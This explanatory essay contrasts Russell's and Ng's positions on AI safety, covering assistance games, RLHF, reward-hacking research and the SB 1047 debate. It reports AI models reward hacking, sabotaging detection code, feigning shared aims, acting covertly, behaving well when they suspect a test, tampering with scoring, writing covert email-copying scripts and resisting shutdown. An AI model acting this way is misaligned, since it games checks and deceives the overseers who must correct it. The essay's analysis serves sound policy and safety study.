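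Russell replied to the blog that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper. The machine begins with a weak prior, meaning it has no strong initial view of what people want, and its beliefs converge only gradually. He also rejected the complaint that learning preferences merely replaces the problem of writing down human values with the problem of writing down the right rule for learning them. He said that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, a correct algorithm for finding it is real progress even though it isn't the answer.

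Yudkowsky agreed with part of this. He accepted that a rule that correctly learned human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that nobody has such a rule, and that a machine with a wrong one "just goes and does the meta-learned thing you don't want". A machine with a perfect rule still wouldn't let people shut it down, although they would no longer need to.

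Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether designers can make the machine's initial uncertainty broad enough, and its reading of human behaviour accurate enough, for it to learn what people actually want. One of the guarantees in Russell's essay depends on this, as it holds only "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of the machine's initial beliefs. *Support* here means the set of preferences that the machine considers possible. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the off switch, because an off switch is most valuable when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and uncertainty guarantees that the machine will defer to people only if the designers have made no such mistake.

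Another difficulty arises even when the design contains no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, considers a robot and a person who can't see all of the same facts. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the finding as private information leading "even aligned agents to resist shutdown". If the robot knows that the cheap hotel has flooded and the robot's owner doesn't, it learns little from her refusal of the expensive one about what she would want if she knew. The robot could tell her about the flood, but the systems Russell worries about are far more capable than people and might know a great deal that they couldn't explain in time.

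### Preferences as the wrong target

All these objections share the premise that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and others reject this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences don't capture everything people mean by their values, and that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role in society and that the people it affects can agree on. When a good doctor refuses to prescribe a drug that a patient wants, for example, she follows professional standards without first calculating which outcome he would rank highest.

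Russell's essay lists several unsolved problems: what a machine should do about people with evil preferences, how it should decide when its actions affect several people who disagree, and how to ensure that it doesn't change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He treats these as open research problems within his approach. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they would be reasons to start from agreed standards instead of preferences. But this brings back some of the old difficulty, because someone has to write the standards down or the machine has to learn them from examples.

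### Solving larger games

An assistance game is useful only if a computer can work out how to play it. The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning showed that a computer could treat the two players as one planner, who decides in advance what the person will do for every possible θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans for the person's next move alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Malik, Palaniappan, Russell and colleagues, gave a way to avoid listing all these plans, using the fact that the person knows her own θ. The method also works when the person isn't perfectly rational.

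Even so, the games stayed small for years. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work had about ten possible preferences or fewer, in small grid worlds where the person wanted things like lemons or gemstones. The paper's program, also called AssistanceZero, helps someone build in Minecraft, a block-building computer game, without knowing which of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals she has. *The Oversight Game* calls this the first scalable approach to assistance games, and adds that such games may have advantages over the usual way of training language models from people's ratings.

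AssistanceZero is also relevant to an objection in the Astral Codex Ten post. Engineers train most modern AI systems by adjusting a large network until its outputs score well, and the post argues that this process has no natural place for uncertainty about human preferences. It adds that earlier successes, such as Ng's helicopters, used a different kind of system. Russell replied that the objection applies only to systems based entirely on deep learning, and pointed out that the game-playing program AlphaZero combines deep learning with old-fashioned search. AssistanceZero builds on the same line of game-playing research. This supports Russell's claim that such hybrids are possible, but doesn't show that the most capable systems will be hybrids.

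Theorists are still working on guarantees. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) credits both AssistanceZero and the method of Malik and colleagues with good results in practice, but notes that no one has proved that a learning program of this kind will play assistance games optimally. Finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general, even when the players share a goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points to another difficulty. The meaning of a person's action depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else. For example, the person who made one paperclip and one staple conveyed something different if she was teaching than if she was just making office supplies.

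*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the off-switch game because its robot never really learns the person's preferences. The paper proposes a game in which the person sends the robot messages about her preferences, but it keeps Russell's central idea that a machine must represent its own uncertainty and defer to people when it is unsure. A Minecraft player is well placed to send such messages because she can see when the program puts a block in the wrong place and remove the block before the program builds further.

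## Preference learning in language models: two readings

Assistance games had little influence on how companies trained their chatbots. The companies used a simpler kind of preference learning, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer.

Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was closer to the behaviour they wanted. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips. Shane Legg, one of the co-authors, had called in 2015 for more work on controlling AI.

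### From comparisons to a reward

A language model starts as a program trained to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of human writing. At first it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Companies usually then train it on example answers written by people, and after that use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The Batch's *Google’s Answer to GPT-4, Europe's Restrictions on AI, Open Source’s New Champion*, a December 2023 issue of the newsletter Ng's company publishes, describes RLHF in two steps. Engineers first fit a reward function to people's ratings of the model's answers, then tune the model to give answers with a high reward.

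In the usual version, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. To turn such choices into rewards, engineers have to assume something about how people choose. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

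Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If raters choose A 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so A's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The rewards could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100, because the comparisons fix only the difference. This ambiguity is harmless because adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change which answer is best, just as a potential-based bonus doesn't change the best route for the bicycle.

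The formula also makes predictions that can be wrong. If raters prefer B to a third answer, C, 80% of the time, then A's reward is 2.77 higher than C's, and raters should prefer A to C 94% of the time. But raters might prefer A to B and B to C for their accuracy, yet prefer C to A because C is much friendlier. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle of preferences.

Even the size of the difference depends on an assumption about human error. The formula above is the off-switch paper's, with β, its measure of how prone people are to mistakes, set to 1. If the raters are more careless and β is 2, the same 80% implies a difference of 2.77. The size of the difference can't be inferred from the choices without knowing how careless the raters were.

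Engineers then train a second neural network, the *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. They adjust it until the formula gives the raters' recorded choices the highest possible probability. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The reward model scores the finished answer. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from this score for moving away from the original language model, because the reward model may be badly wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy gives A 80% of the time, matching the rate at which raters preferred it. With a weight of 0.5, it gives A 94% of the time.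 A weak penalty can therefore make the chatbot almost always give an answer that raters prefer only moderately.

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger.

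### How close this is to inverse reinforcement learning

RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning both infer a reward from what people do, and a machine then maximises it. Ng and Abbeel's driving program needed a person to list the features that might matter. The reward model in RLHF learns its features from text, so nobody has to remember to list them.

But in inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task, while in RLHF, a person judges the machine's attempts at it. Judging lets people teach a machine things they can't do themselves, such as a one-legged backflip, but it also rewards the machine for whatever looks good to them. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object had learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

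Some researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models more directly. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats writing as a series of decisions and infers a reward from example texts. Wulfmeier's team found that this could preserve more variety in a model's answers than ordinary imitation while still doing well on the task. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), by Joselowitz and colleagues, tries to recover the reward behind the behaviour of language models already trained to avoid toxic language. More than one reward function fitted, the problem Ng and Russell had described in 2000.

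RLHF also lacks the uncertainty about what people want that Russell considers essential for safety. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell pointed out that common kinds of reinforcement learning agent have no representation of their objective. The reward exists only in the training process, so the agent cannot assess whether the objective is wrong. The usual RLHF algorithms produce agents of this kind. A chatbot may still ask what a user meant, but because raters liked such questions, not because it calculates the value of the answer.

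### Ng's attempt to get GPT-4 to destroy humanity

Ng sees the results of RLHF as evidence that people can make AI safe through practice. In his letter in The Batch, written a week after he spoke at a US Senate forum, he recalled that a year earlier a language model might have surprised an innocent user with toxic answers or dangerous instructions, and said that RLHF and related techniques had made this much less likely. He credited the observation to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

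He also described an experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Users could give GPT-4 functions, pieces of software that it could choose to run. Ng gave it one that would supposedly start a global nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that people are the biggest cause of them. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never ran the function and chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that the chance of an AI wiping out humanity by accident, while pursuing "an innocent but poorly specified goal", seemed vanishingly small.

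The experiment is good evidence against the simplest version of the paperclip story. Ng's instruction was badly specified because it didn't say that anyone should survive, but GPT-4 responded as if the instruction had said so. GPT-4 could fill in what was missing because its training had evidently given it some of the information about people's values that Russell had pointed to in books and films.

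A run of refusals can't rule out rare failures, however. A model that would start the war in one attempt out of a thousand would still have a 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, chance of refusing 50 times in a row. An experimenter would need about 3,000 independent refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a thousand. Ng doesn't say how many attempts he made. He used the same example about carbon emissions in his statement for the Senate forum, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, and put the chance of a leading system going wrong in this way below 0.1%. That figure is his judgement, and an informal test of one model could not have measured it.

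More importantly, Ng's experiment didn't involve a misspecified reward. GPT-4 received the request to "reduce emissions" after its training. Its training reward was based on which answers people liked, and people dislike answers that start nuclear wars. Testing Russell's concern would require training a model on a wrong reward and seeing what it learned. In the bicycle example, the fault was in the training reward, and no later instruction would have revealed or removed it.

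Ng wrote that models are "smart enough to know" that they should obey the law and avoid harm by default. But a model can know what people want without doing it. Russell has never worried that highly capable machines would be unable to work out that people do not want to die.

### Ng's later statements

Ng's view of how people shape AI systems has changed little since then. In a December 2025 NBC News article, *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*, he stressed how much manual work goes into preparing data and training a model to do even one set of things. He was arguing that human-level AI is still distant, but the remark also fits his view of AI as a product that people build, and can therefore correct, piece by piece.

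In October 2026 he compared AI to a hammer, which nobody blames when someone dents a wall with it. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should "hold the humans that are driving the AI responsible". He added that businesses have an incentive to blame a rogue AI for their own actions, and he saw no sense in treating AI as if it had a soul.

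This is a reasonable argument about responsibility, and Russell, who wants companies to prove their systems safe, doesn't need to dispute it. It is less relevant to whether people can steer AI systems. The owner of a lorry with faulty brakes is responsible for what it hits, even if the driver can't stop it. Ng accepts that engineers still have important work to do in order to "corral" AI systems, so he doesn't claim that anyone can steer them perfectly now, but he expects steering to keep improving faster than the danger grows.

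### Russell's claim about imitation

Russell thinks the safety problem begins before RLHF. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, he criticised the industry for building capable systems first and trying to make them safe later. According to Mint (2026), he said this could not work because training language models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe", and no amount of "papering over" would fix it. In an interview that week, carried by the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, he described the systems as imitators of human beings to explain why companies would naturally use them to replace workers. Imitation is also central to his argument about safety.

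People write to achieve goals such as selling something, winning an argument, keeping a job or being admired. A program that predicts their words very well may do so partly by developing something that works like those goals, and its training doesn't teach it that the goals belong to other people. If the program then acts in the world, it may pursue the goals for itself. Russell and his colleagues warned about this mistake in 2016 with the example of a robot that ends up wanting coffee for itself.

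Russell doesn't object to machines learning from what people write. He told 80,000 Hours that a machine could start with what it learned from books and then refine it for each person it met. In his design, the machine would treat a novel about a poisoner as evidence about what people want, including that they don't want to be poisoned. By contrast, the first stage of a language model's training rewards predicting the poisoner's next lie as much as predicting the detective's next question.

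The model won't necessarily adopt the poisoner's aims. A program can predict both players' moves in a chess game without trying to win for either side. Human writing contains so many conflicting goals that a model couldn't pursue them all, and RLHF is meant to select the helpful and honest ones. Russell's argument is a reason to think unwanted goals might survive this selection, but only experiments can show whether they do.

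### Models that learn to cheat

The most relevant experiments involve *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, as the circling bicycle did. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 model programming and research tasks and checked its runs for cheating. On one set of tasks, METR found cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). On another, where o3 could usually see how the scoring worked, it found cheating in 39 of 128 (30%). In one of these tasks, o3 had to make a calculation run faster, and it wrote a program that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already worked out.

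METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user would have wanted this behaviour, and it answered no every time. This undermines Ng's inference from what a model knows to what it does, because o3 could state the user's wishes correctly and had still acted against them. But the cheating did no serious harm, and METR caught it by reading the records, so the study also fits Ng's view that engineers find faults early.

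MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran something close to the experiment that Ng's test left out. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they took a model trained only to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks they knew it could cheat on, taken from Anthropic's own training. One trick was to make a program stop early with a signal that the scoring software counted as success.

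The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to behave badly in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

The team then tried to correct the model with ordinary RLHF. Its answers in conversation became acceptable, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. A tester who only chatted with it, as Ng chatted with GPT-4, would have thought it was fixed. This is an example of what Russell calls papering over the problem.

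Preventing the cheating worked better, and so did RLHF on a wider variety of situations. The most surprising repair was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The researchers think human writing links cheating with other kinds of dishonesty, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions also learns to be dishonest in other ways. If they are right, Russell has good reason to worry about what models absorb from text. But the damage began with a faulty reward, and the team found several ways to prevent it, which is the kind of progress Ng expects. The researchers also deliberately set up the conditions for cheating, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how often commercial models commit sabotage.

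### Better behaviour, and behaviour under test

The strongest figures for improvement come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained models to reason about written rules against *covert actions*, such as lying to a user or secretly withholding information that a task required, before acting. They then tested the models in 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

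A thirtyfold reduction is a large success for a single method, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that later training can't change anything important. But the researchers read the models' step-by-step reasoning and found that, after training, the models more often said they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the team altered the reasoning to strengthen this belief and more common when they altered it to weaken the belief. Some of the improvement may therefore apply only when a model thinks someone is checking. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a paper from MIRI, which had funded Carey's work, cites the study as evidence that models can behave innocently to pass tests they would otherwise fail.

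The same doubt applies to Ng's experiment. Ng gave GPT-4 a button for nuclear war and hinted that people were the problem, so it had plenty of clues that the situation wasn't real. GPT-4 was much weaker than o3, and nothing in Ng's letter suggests that it detected this. But the more capable a model is, the less its refusal in such an obvious test can show.

By 2026, developers were also finding these faults in agents that nobody had deliberately trained to misbehave. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, outside reviewers found that some of the OpenAI agents behind the attack on Hugging Face had tried to interfere with how their performance was scored.

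In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who wasn't authorised to receive it, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* reports that OpenAI suspected but wasn't certain that the behaviour came from training models to resist *prompt injections*, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads. If so, fixing one fault had caused another. This happens in other fields of engineering too, and Ng's aeroplanes became safer despite it, but it is a bigger problem when the developer isn't certain what caused the new fault, as here.

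Narayanan and Kapoor, on whom Ng relied in 2023, have also put more weight on safeguards outside the model. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published on their site in September 2026, argues that alignment alone is not enough to prevent such incidents. It recommends better methods for restricting what agents can do, regardless of their training, and expresses cautious optimism that these methods can keep up with more capable models.

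## The US Senate and California's SB 1047, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called on all AI laboratories to pause development of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His open letter of 2015 had asked only for research. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed the 2023 letter, and The Decoder soon counted 1,125 names. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell complained that people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research.

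Two months later Russell signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that called for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, also signed it, as did Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Fortune (2023) suggested that the lack of detail had attracted Altman and Amodei because signing committed them to nothing.

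Ng first responded on Twitter with "I don't get it", according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. In a letter to his newsletter's readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (Ng, 2023), he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, so he promised to talk to people who were worried and report back.

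That autumn, Ng reported in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (Ng, 2023) that some of the people he had spoken to feared someone would use AI to make a biological weapon. Others feared AI would wipe people out without noticing, as people have wiped out other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He had also heard that some high-school students were wary of AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction.

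### One in ten million

On 6 December 2023, Ng and Russell both took part in a US Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (U.S. Senate, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*). Axios (2023) described the forums as closed-door sessions that industry and policymakers hoped would lay the groundwork for legislation. According to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), the organisers asked for written statements of up to five pages, so Ng and Russell answered the same question at similar length for the same senators.

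In his statement, Ng proposed a way to replace vague fears with numbers. The analyst lists the steps that would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, estimates the probability of each and multiplies them. He tried this on an AI takeover that leads to human extinction within 100 years:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He put this below 0.1%.
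2. The other leading systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it. He put this below 1%.
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps through access to nuclear weapons or skill at manipulating people into using them. He put this below 1% too.

The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million. At that rate, he wrote, this cause would lead to extinction about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. He asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to do such work properly.

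The method is useful because a critic can point to the number he disputes. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and this makes Ng's second number hard to defend. If one company's system goes rogue because of a training method that every company uses, the other systems may have the same fault. If the chance that they fail to stop it is 50%, the product rises to one in 200,000. A system that has got past all the others is probably very capable, so 1% may be too low for the last step as well. If that probability is also 50%, the product is one in 4,000.

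Ng's evidence for the first number was that the systems of 2023 already knew people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. But his estimate covers a century, in which companies might release 500 leading systems. To keep the chance that any of them goes rogue below 0.1%, the average chance for each has to be about one in 500,000. If each system had a one in 1,000 chance, independent of the others, the chance that at least one goes rogue would be 39%. Combined with the 50% figures, that gives about a 10% chance of extinction.

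None of these replacement numbers has better support than Ng's. Reasonable-looking inputs can move the answer from one in 10 million to one in ten, so the arithmetic can't settle the dispute until someone has evidence for the inputs. The choice of inputs matters for policy. With eight billion people alive, a risk of one in 10 million corresponds to an average of 800 deaths over the century, fewer than road crashes cause worldwide in a day, while a risk of one in 4,000 corresponds to two million.

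Ng's last step requires the system to kill every human, which he thought would be very hard even for a future AI. His estimate therefore leaves out the permanent loss of control that Russell also fears.

Russell did not give the senators a probability. In his statement for the forum, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he argued that nobody knows how to "ensure with absolute certainty" that general AI, which matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect, would remain safe. He called further development with current levels of safety an unacceptable risk. Regulators don't require absolute certainty that aircraft are safe. Without even a rough probability, a senator couldn't weigh the danger of general AI against its benefits. Russell had valued those benefits at about 14 quadrillion dollars in July, in his *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.

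He did address how an AI system without a body could do great harm, which bears on Ng's last step. Such systems could already send email, buy goods such as made-to-order DNA, and hire people to carry out tasks. He thought they might also gain access to remotely piloted weapons.

### Timing and present dangers

Neither statement to the forum gives its author's own date for general AI. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell said that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce it by themselves. He thought it would need several conceptual breakthroughs, including a consistent internal model of the world, a way of building on earlier discoveries and the ability to plan over long periods. His example was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away. Physicists drew on centuries of earlier work to build it, and he did not see even the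 beginning of an idea of how a language model could do anything similar.

Ng had long said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, so he could have accepted most of that passage. Unlike Ng, Russell concluded from it that preparation should start early, as in his asteroid example. He thought it very difficult to predict when someone would find the missing pieces, and every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt that general AI was much closer than previously estimated.

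They also disagreed about the danger of chatbots helping people make biological weapons, which didn't depend on general AI. Russell cited an experiment with students at MIT, in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them from synthetic DNA. He wanted systems that give such help off the market. Ng answered this kind of worry by pointing out that ChatGPT gives sensible advice on how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. He thought the laboratory work for a biological weapon and the spread of one were still very hard too, and most of the biologists he had asked seemed to agree. He also expected a warning, because drug companies would probably use AI to produce many cheap cures before a poorly funded terrorist could use it to make a disease. The MIT experiment doesn't refute him, because it tested what chatbots would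 tell students and nobody in it had to make anything.

Russell and Ng nearly agreed about social media. Both quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal's remark that Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on the issue, and both wanted researchers to have access to data from the large platforms. Ng argued for transparency by pointing out that YouTube had for years tuned its recommendations to maximise engagement, and that even its employees were not broadly aware that this amplified hateful content. Russell cited systems with misspecified objectives like this one as an early example of how people could lose control of more capable systems.

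### What to regulate, and who has to prove it

Ng wanted Congress to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. He compared the technology to an electric motor and its applications to the blender or car that the motor drives. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but a person could use either to make a dangerous medical device or to power a laboratory that produces a biological weapon. Ng therefore thought that regulating AI models by the computing used to train them, as a recent White House executive order had proposed, made no more sense than regulating motors by horsepower. He wanted stricter rules for risky uses, such as medical devices, and for products that reach many people.

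Russell wanted rules for the systems themselves as well as for their uses. In July he proposed a new federal agency, licences for companies, and registration of hardware, software and possibly large training runs. Companies would have to give each system a shutdown mechanism that also worked on all its copies, and use it if, for example, the system began to replicate itself. He also suggested designing computers to run only software that came with evidence of its safety. At first a digital signature from an authorised producer might be enough, and later the software could include a mathematical proof that it was safe.

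In December Russell focused on the principle, taken from nuclear power, aviation and medicine, that developers should "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before releasing them. He admitted that "safe" was too general and ill-defined as a requirement. At a minimum, he wanted proof that a system would not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. A system that crossed one of these "red lines" would have to come off the market at once.

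Ng put the burden of proof on the people who were worried. He compared proving that AI won't kill everyone to proving that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy humanity. Nobody has evidence of such aliens, but companies are openly trying to build what Russell fears, so it is reasonable to ask them for a serious answer. Ng was right, though, that nobody can prove AI harmless in general, and with his red lines Russell tries to ask for something narrower.

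### California's bill

Congress passed no such law, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed a bipartisan bill on the safety of advanced AI (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February as SB 1047, and it passed the state Senate in May and the Assembly on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

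Until 2027 the bill would mainly have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, at a cost of over $100 million, as the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* specifies. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol and let the state's Attorney General see it in full, as the California Legislature's *SB 1047* sets out;
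- keep the ability to shut the model down, undergo an outside audit every year and report safety incidents, which Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024) lists among the main duties;
- keep a model off the market if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

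The bill required much less than Russell had asked of the US Senate. He supported it anyway, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which he signed with Bengio, Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licence or permission to train or release a model, and that companies would assess their own risks. They thought some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades".

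They also argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies shouldn't mind being accountable for them. That is true of liability for a rogue AI, because a company pays nothing if no AI goes rogue. But it has to pay for audits and protocols whether or not the danger is real, and it could also face liability for the more realistic risk that someone commits a crime with its model.

Ng objected mainly to liability for other people's crimes. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), a letter about an earlier draft of the bill, he imagined a law that made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use of a motor. Manufacturers would close down or make motors too small to be useful, which would prevent guided bombs but also deprive the public of blenders and dialysis machines. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and Ng noted that no one knew how to stop people from retraining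 one to remove the effects of RLHF. Liability would therefore hurt makers of open models most.

Russell had told the Senate the same thing about open models, and called removing their safeguards "trivially easy". He concluded that open models greatly increased every risk he had listed, and that every copy should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Ng concluded that it was unfair to hold developers responsible for something they couldn't prevent. Both conclusions follow from this fact, and choosing between them depends on how bad the worst misuse would be and how much good open models do. Ng thought open models did a lot of good, including for safety, because academics can study them and find their faults.

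By the time the Assembly voted, amendments had weakened the bill. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the final version required developers to take reasonable care, the usual standard in common law, but not to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), which TIME published the day after the vote, Ng acknowledged that some amendments had made the bill "less bad". But he still objected that no developer could guarantee its technology wouldn't be misused. The final bill didn't require such a guarantee.

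Ng's complaint that the requirements were ambiguous was more persuasive. Courts can judge whether a surgeon took reasonable care because surgeons have established practices. Developers of the largest AI models had few such practices, and a company couldn't be sure in advance what a judge would consider reasonable. Ng expected companies to hire "armies of lawyers". The Los Angeles Times (2024) granted that the objections to the bill were not frivolous, but urged the governor to approve it, arguing that a veto would signal that no regulation was acceptable until a catastrophe happened.

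### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

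Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He quoted Newsom's criticism that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Ng called for laws based on science instead of science fiction.

Newsom's objection about high-risk settings resembles Ng's argument about applications. But Newsom also wrote that he disagreed with anyone who said there was no problem to solve, that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "safety protocols must be adopted". His worry about small models could justify a law that covers more of the technology, which Ng would like less than SB 1047.

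In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It left out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and annual outside audits.

### Is an AI model like a motor?

Ng's own research is a good argument for his distinction. The driving program that he and Abbeel trained in 2004 posed no danger to pedestrians on its highway, because there were none, but it would have been lethal in a town. An inspector couldn't have judged whether the program was safe without knowing where it would be used.

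But governments do regulate motors. The US Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for electric ones because an inefficient motor wastes power in whatever machine it drives. The best objection to Ng is that some dangerous faults in AI systems may likewise be present in every application of a model. A robot that covers its off switch to avoid interruption has a reason to do so whether it is delivering coffee or medicine. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on tasks where it could cheat, and it later misbehaved in situations unrelated to those tasks. A regulator who supervised medical devices and cars separately would have to find the same fault in each, and might not examine a general-purpose agent that belonged to neither category.

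Ng's estimate for the Senate has the same difficulty. The scenario he considered begins with one of the top AI systems going rogue. That is a fault in the system, and rules for applications would do little to prevent it. Ng can leave this danger out of his proposals because he thinks it is vanishingly unlikely, so his distinction between technology and applications can't reassure someone who doesn't already accept his estimate.

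Ng can reply that a motor's efficiency is easy to measure, while nobody has a reliable test for a model's tendency to go rogue. Lawmakers then use the amount of computing instead, which burdens harmless uses. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, made a similar point in the law school's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, where he called the bill's safeguards overkill for an AI that writes poetry.

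That problem is less serious for SB 1047, which used size and cost to decide which developers had to look for danger, not to prove that a model was dangerous. This only assumes that the largest models are a sensible place to start looking. Ng also accepts a rough threshold of this kind, since he wants stricter rules for products with 100 million users than for those with 100. His threshold would miss a powerful model still in the laboratory with no users yet, and California's would miss a dangerous small one.

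### Could anyone prove a system safe?

The best objection to Russell's demand is that no developer of a general-purpose system could meet it. He told the Senate in July 2023 that nobody could yet write a criterion that would prohibit exactly the systems that pose an existential risk. He also said that assistance games, his own proposal, were not nearly developed enough to be a required design, and that existing methods such as RLHF were like nuclear reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". A strict rule would therefore have effectively banned chatbots, including their uses in medicine and education.

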